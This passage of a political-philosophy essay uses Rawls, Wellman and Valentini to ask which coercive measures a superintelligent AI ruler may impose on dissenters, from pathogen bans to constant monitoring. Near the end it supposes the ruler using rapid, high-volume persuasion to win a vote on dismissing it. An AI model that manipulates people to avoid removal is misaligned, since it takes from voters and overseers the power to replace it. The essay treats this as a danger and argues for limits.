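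The ruler has no comparable record of predicting what sects will do, and being right about rivers doesn't show that it is right about religious movements. Acting on such predictions also prevents anyone from testing them, because if the ruler closes the schools and no war comes, nobody will know whether one would have come. The ruler could build a record by sealing its predictions about many sects, leaving the sects alone and checking the predictions ten years later. It could not do this for a war too terrible to risk, but a war twenty years away is not imminent, and in the meantime the ruler can watch for signs that anyone would recognize, such as the sect buying weapons.

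Rawls holds that people who accept a religious authority they believe to be infallible are exercising their own liberty, and that they stay free to change their minds. The same applies to the ruler, even though a supporter might argue that its judgment is so good that we should treat it as infallible. The nine in ten may let the ruler guide their faith, but their trust gives it no power over the refuser's faith. Their vote does not give it that power either, since Rawls denies that a government has any right to do what a majority wants in questions of religion.

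This standard applies to conscience. Rawls thinks similar arguments support other freedoms, though not always as convincingly. Many of the things a ruler controls are not basic liberties, and a ruler may close a bridge, for example, because it will probably fail.

The refuser's rejection of the ruler is a matter of conscience, and the ruler might be inclined to treat it as a warning sign. Rawls discusses a harder case, a sect that would suppress everyone else's religion if it could. Its members have no right to complain if others suppress theirs, but others may curb the sect only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their security is in danger, partly because people who enjoy the freedoms of a just constitution tend to become attached to it. Most refusers don't want to suppress anybody, so they have a stronger claim than the sect to be left alone. The ruler may stop the obstructing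 refuser because she cuts cables, but it has no such reason to restrict the complying refuser.

### How capability reduces what is necessary

Under the second limit, the ruler's power over individuals shrinks as its capability grows, although supporters usually cite that capability as a reason to give it more power. The refuser had to burn her potatoes because nobody had another way to stop the blight. If the ruler can now breed a resistant potato in a week, it is no longer permitted to burn anyone's field. If it can find a virus in a town's sewage, it no longer has a reason to test people at their doors.

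The ruler cannot call a measure necessary just because it is cheap. Watching a refuser might cost it a cent a day, while a vaccine that made this unnecessary might cost a billion dollars. The ruler should pay for the vaccine unless the money would have to come from people in greater need. It also shouldn't benefit from its own neglect. If it skipped vaccine research for ten years because quarantines were easier, it may still have to quarantine people when an epidemic comes, but it must also start the research.

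Some dangers do not shrink as the ruler becomes more capable, and they may even grow. The knowledge that helps it design vaccines could also help a small group design a disease. Suppose ten thousand laboratories could make a lethal virus, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance of at least one release each year is then almost one in ten. If a release would kill ten million people, that means about a million deaths a year on average. If the ruler could stop every outbreak after a thousand deaths, the average would fall to about a hundred, and inspecting every laboratory would be much harder to justify. But a virus that spread for months before anyone felt ill might be everywhere before the ruler could respond, and preventing its release would be the only protection.

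A single refusal also matters far more here than with a levy, because a ban on making such a virus fails if one laboratory in ten thousand ignores it. The ruler therefore can't exempt refusers from this ban, though it can exempt them from many other things.

The ruler must still choose the gentlest control that works. For example, machines that assemble DNA could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and refuse to make any that match. Inspectors could then visit only laboratories whose machines lacked the check. Because the ruler gains power whenever it finds a measure necessary, it should also publish the alternatives it rejected and let independent people test its reasons.

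### Seven measures

The table applies these limits to seven measures, on the assumption that the ruler's order is otherwise just.

| Measure | Duty to rescue | Natural duty of justice |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on making deadly pathogens | Permitted. One maker could kill millions, and obeying the ban costs most people nothing. | Permitted. Making pathogens is not a basic liberty, and the ban protects everyone's life and freedom. |
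| Inspection of a laboratory | Permitted if the laboratory could cause a disaster and no gentler check would do. | Permitted under public rules that cover every such laboratory, whoever owns it. |
| Levy | Permitted for removing serious peril, if the ruler needs the money and the shares are fair and affordable. | Permitted for anything justice requires, including fair opportunity. |
| Medical treatment for the refuser's own good | Not permitted. The peril falls on nobody else. | Not permitted unless her reason or will has evidently failed. |
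| Life-saving treatment of a refuser's child | Permitted. The child is another person in peril. | Permitted. The child will probably want to have lived, whatever else she wants. |
| Constant monitoring | Not permitted unless a catastrophe threatens and nothing narrower would prevent it. | Not permitted unless it protects more liberty than it takes from everyone. |
| Oath of allegiance | Not permitted. Swearing rescues nobody. | Not permitted. It violates liberty of conscience. |

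Forcing treatment on a refuser for her own good seems wrong, but the ruler could appeal to Rawls, who allows others to override a person's wishes when she cannot look after her own interests, perhaps because she is a child or badly injured. The ruler might argue that every human is in that condition compared with a superintelligence. But then the nine in ten were in it too when they voted, and their authorization is worth no more than her refusal. If adults are competent enough to choose a ruler, they are competent enough to turn down a medicine. Rawls also requires the failure of reason to be "evident", and disagreeing with a better doctor is not evidence of such a failure.

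He allows some paternalism. People who know they can be foolish might rationally agree to penalties that discourage foolish acts, and this could justify a small fine for not wearing a seat belt. Forced surgery goes much further, because it leaves her no choice. If she has lost the ability to decide, the ruler has to follow her own settled aims as far as it knows them. If she wrote while she was well that she wanted no more operations, the ruler still may not operate when she falls into a coma.

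A refuser's child has not refused anything herself. Suppose a six-year-old girl will bleed to death without a transfusion, but her mother believes a transfusion would damn the girl. If the ruler treated the girl, her mother would suffer terribly, and we should take that seriously. But the girl's life is at stake, and the claim that treatment endangers her soul has the same weakness as Aquinas's argument. Rawls says that people who choose for others should go by what those others will want at maturity, whatever else they want. The girl must survive if she is to decide as an adult whether to share her mother's faith.

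This doesn't give the ruler a right to take over as the better parent. If a painful treatment would probably add only two months to the girl's life, the mother should decide, because reasonable parents could disagree about it. If the ruler predicts that the girl will develop a fatal disease at forty, and treatment at twenty would work as well as treatment at six, the ruler should wait and ask her. It may not take her away just because it predicts that another family would make her happier, since being less happy than she might have been isn't serious peril.

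Constant monitoring is the hardest case. The ruler might promise that its machines would monitor everyone, delete the record of everything harmless and alert somebody only when they detected a weapon. A person who trusted this promise might hardly notice the monitoring. But a refuser couldn't check whether the ruler was keeping the promise, and people who think they are being watched may be afraid to plan a campaign against the ruler, so monitoring puts political as well as private liberty at risk.

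Even very accurate monitoring would flag many innocent people. If one adult in a million is planning a massacre, there are about 6,000 of them among six billion adults. A system that found every one of them and wrongly flagged only one harmless person in a hundred would flag 60 million harmless people, so only about one flagged person in ten thousand would be dangerous. Even if it wrongly flagged only one in a million, about half of those flagged would be harmless. Being flagged could justify a closer look at someone, but not locking them up.

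Usually the ruler can watch dangerous materials instead of people, as with the check on DNA machines. But if anyone could make a plague from kitchen supplies and no other defense worked, neither Wellman's argument nor Rawls's would clearly rule out watching kitchens. The ruler would have to prove the danger with evidence that people could assess, watch everyone's kitchen, including those of the people who voted for it, and stop as soon as it found another defense. Forbidding the monitoring would mean accepting the plague, though some readers will still take this conclusion as a reason to reject both arguments.

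Rawls thinks that the state may not punish people for abandoning a religion or for having none, and the same reasoning should protect someone who won't swear an oath professing faith in a ruler. Forcing her to swear allegiance wouldn't help the ruler learn whom it can trust either, because an oath sworn out of fear is no evidence of what she will do. The ruler may, however, ask an applicant for inspector to swear that she will report honestly, because she can turn down the job.

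### Whether people may be forced to help at all

The verdict on the levy assumes that the ruler may make people help one another. In October 2012 Glenda Moore was driving away from Hurricane Sandy on Staten Island with her sons, aged two and four, when her car got stuck and the current pulled the boys away. She knocked on several doors, but nobody helped her, and both boys died. New York law does not require people to help strangers, so prosecutors could not charge the neighbors. Three months later Congress set aside $51 billion from compulsory taxes for the hurricane's victims. Valentini, in *Social Samaritan Justice*, asks whether it makes sense to force people to give money but not to help someone at their door.

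Her answer depends on the difference between justice and beneficence. A duty of justice protects someone's fair share of freedom. That person has a right that others perform it, and a government that enforces it wrongs nobody. A duty of beneficence is a duty to use what is rightfully ours for other people's good. We act wrongly if we ignore it, but anyone who forces us to perform it wrongs us in at least one respect. If helping strangers were only a duty of beneficence, the ruler would wrong the refuser a little each time it made her help, even when forcing her was right overall.

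Valentini thinks it is hard to explain why Moore had a right to her neighbors' help, even if it seems obvious that she did. The neighbors could easily have helped her, but they could also have helped hundreds of other people by giving to charity, and not all of those people have a right to their help. Valentini imagines two travelers on the same excursion. Tom has hired Jack as his guide, and Greg is walking alone. If both are injured, Jack ought to help both, but only Tom has an obvious right to his help.

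Membership in the same society supplies what is missing in Greg's case. Members limit one another's freedom through common rules, so they owe each other rules that leave everyone roughly equally free. The state therefore has a duty of justice to help members in need, and a bystander sometimes performs that duty on the state's behalf. Valentini compares the bystander to a professor who pays for a visiting speaker's dinner and gets the money back from the university. She would have the state punish people who refuse to carry out easy rescues and give a tax deduction to those who do.

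Valentini thinks that helping between independent societies is a matter of beneficence. She denies that humanity as a whole owes help to everyone, because humanity, like the people who happen to be sunbathing on a beach, is not organized enough to have duties. A worldwide ruler would change this, because people everywhere would live under common rules and an institution would exist to bear the duty. Valentini says that anyone who thinks we ought to create a global state has to argue for it. But once one existed, her reasoning would seem to give a person in Malawi the same enforceable claim to help that a New Yorker has now.

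Membership of this kind doesn't depend on the refuser's agreement, any more than being one of Waldron's insiders does, so she can be a member even though she will deny it. She has a better objection to the idea that she acts on the ruler's behalf when she opens her door. She can say that she opens it for the mother outside, and there is no legal need to dispute this as long as she opens it.

A trapper who lives far from anyone and shares no rules with other people probably isn't a member. Valentini still allows governments to enforce beneficence in emergencies as the lesser evil, but this wrongs the person they coerce, who then has a claim to compensation. She applies this to people endangered by their own recklessness. A reckless driver has no right of justice to a rescue, so if the state makes someone rescue him, he must compensate the rescuer. Similarly, the ruler may take the trapper's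 boat to reach people in a flood, but it should pay him for its use.

Valentini also answers a worry, drawn from H. M. Malm, that enforcing aid favors some ways of life over others. Suppose an old lady is lying injured in the street on a Sunday morning. One passerby would miss church if he stopped, and another would miss her shift at an animal sanctuary. A law that excused only one of them would rank religion above environmentalism or the reverse. Valentini replies that even a ban on murder burdens an extremist who wants to kill people to protect nature, and that any theory of justice has to assume something about what people need. But she leaves the exact measures of need and burden to public discussion in each society. A ruler that set them by itself would bypass that discussion, even if it chose sensible ones. So the refuser should have a say in how much is too much to ask of her, even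 though she rejects the institution that would enforce the duty.

### Whether the ruler may do more than keep people safe

A duty to rescue permits more than police and courts, because a person can die of hunger or cholera in a perfectly orderly country. If the ruler may tax the refuser to save her neighbors from thieves, it may also tax her to save them from cholera, provided this costs her no more and they need it as much.

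It is less clear that rescue can justify everything a generous welfare state does, such as paying for universities or narrowing the gap between comfortable people and rich ones. Wellman could add equality among citizens as a reason. But if a wish for more equality can override people's dominion over their own affairs, as Amy's seizure can, the presumption in favor of dominion is not very strong. Hessler similarly complains that Wellman calls both liberty and equality core values of liberalism, but she cannot find where he explains what to do when they conflict. *Individual Sovereignty and Political Legitimacy* describes natural rights that do not give way merely because overriding them would have better results. On that view, it is even harder to justify paying for universities by appeal to rescue.

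One might try to justify schools as protection against crime, since young people with good prospects may be less likely to rob anyone. This argument is weaker under a superintelligent ruler, which could probably prevent robberies in other ways. But if the other way is to watch everyone all day, schools may be the gentler measure, and most people would rather pay another forty dollars a year than be watched. To decide whether a measure is necessary, we have to compare how each alternative would affect people, and sometimes the more expensive one will be better.

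Rawls's second principle, on social and economic inequality, supports the larger state directly. So how much the ruler may charge a refuser depends on which argument succeeds. If the ruler charges her $500, of which $300 pays for clinics and flood defenses and $200 for universities, rescue may justify the $300, but the ruler needs an argument from justice for the other $200. That argument is easier to dispute. Klosko observes that helping people in danger is a familiar moral principle, whereas only theorists trying to explain political obligation discuss a natural duty to support just institutions. The argument from justice also requires the ruler's order to be just, which it may not be if people cannot dismiss the ruler.

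### Persuasion in place of force

The ruler might avoid many of these disputes by changing refusers' minds. If it can persuade a farmer to burn her infected field, it doesn't need to send a machine to burn it. The second limit requires it to try persuasion first.

Existing AI systems, which are far from the ruler imagined here, already persuade people very effectively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The strongest humans were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They had chosen the policies, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved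 people 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

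Whether this kind of persuasion respects people's judgment depends on how it works. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. They conclude that the AI wins mostly by supplying more information faster.

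This is partly reassuring, because giving people information is a normal way to appeal to their judgment. But nobody can check 294 words of claims as quickly as the AI can send them. Someone may change her answer because she sees that the argument is right or because she has run out of replies, and the ratings do not show which.

Rawls describes two people of sound mind who hold different religious or philosophical views. A psychological process could convert each to the other's view against their wishes, and both would then sincerely accept their new beliefs. He thinks we still may not use this process on them. So the ruler can't justify its methods by pointing out that the refuser now agrees with it. An ordinary conversation is different because the refuser can end it. It becomes more like Rawls's process if the ruler follows her from one device to the next or exploits a fear she doesn't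 know she has.

Force is in one respect milder than persuasion that works whether or not the ruler is right. After a machine has burned the farmer's field, she still believes the ruler was wrong, and she can say so and vote against it. If the ruler could persuade her in this way, she would lose the field and would no longer object.

The danger is greatest when people vote on whether to keep the ruler. Suppose 70 percent of adults want to dismiss it, and it talks to each of them before the vote. If 48 percent of them changed sides, it would stay in office with about 64 percent of the vote. At the rates that human persuaders achieved, it would get between 47 and 54 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments concerned ordinary British policies and voters in a real campaign would also hear from the other side. But if the ruler can win a vote by talking longer and faster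 than anyone else, the result is weak evidence that people want it to rule.

The ruler can reasonably persuade people as quickly as it likes when the danger is urgent and they can see the evidence, as when it sends a village a picture of the crack in the dam. It should be much more restrained about religion, how people should live and whether they should keep it in power. There it should say who it is, stop when a refuser asks it to, and write no more than she has time to check and answer. Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that limits on length and speed can remove an AI system's advantage over skilled humans, although a superintelligent one might need stricter limits. A ruler that kept to such limits would fail to persuade some refusers it could otherwise have won over, and would have to leave them alone unless it could meet the conditions for using force.
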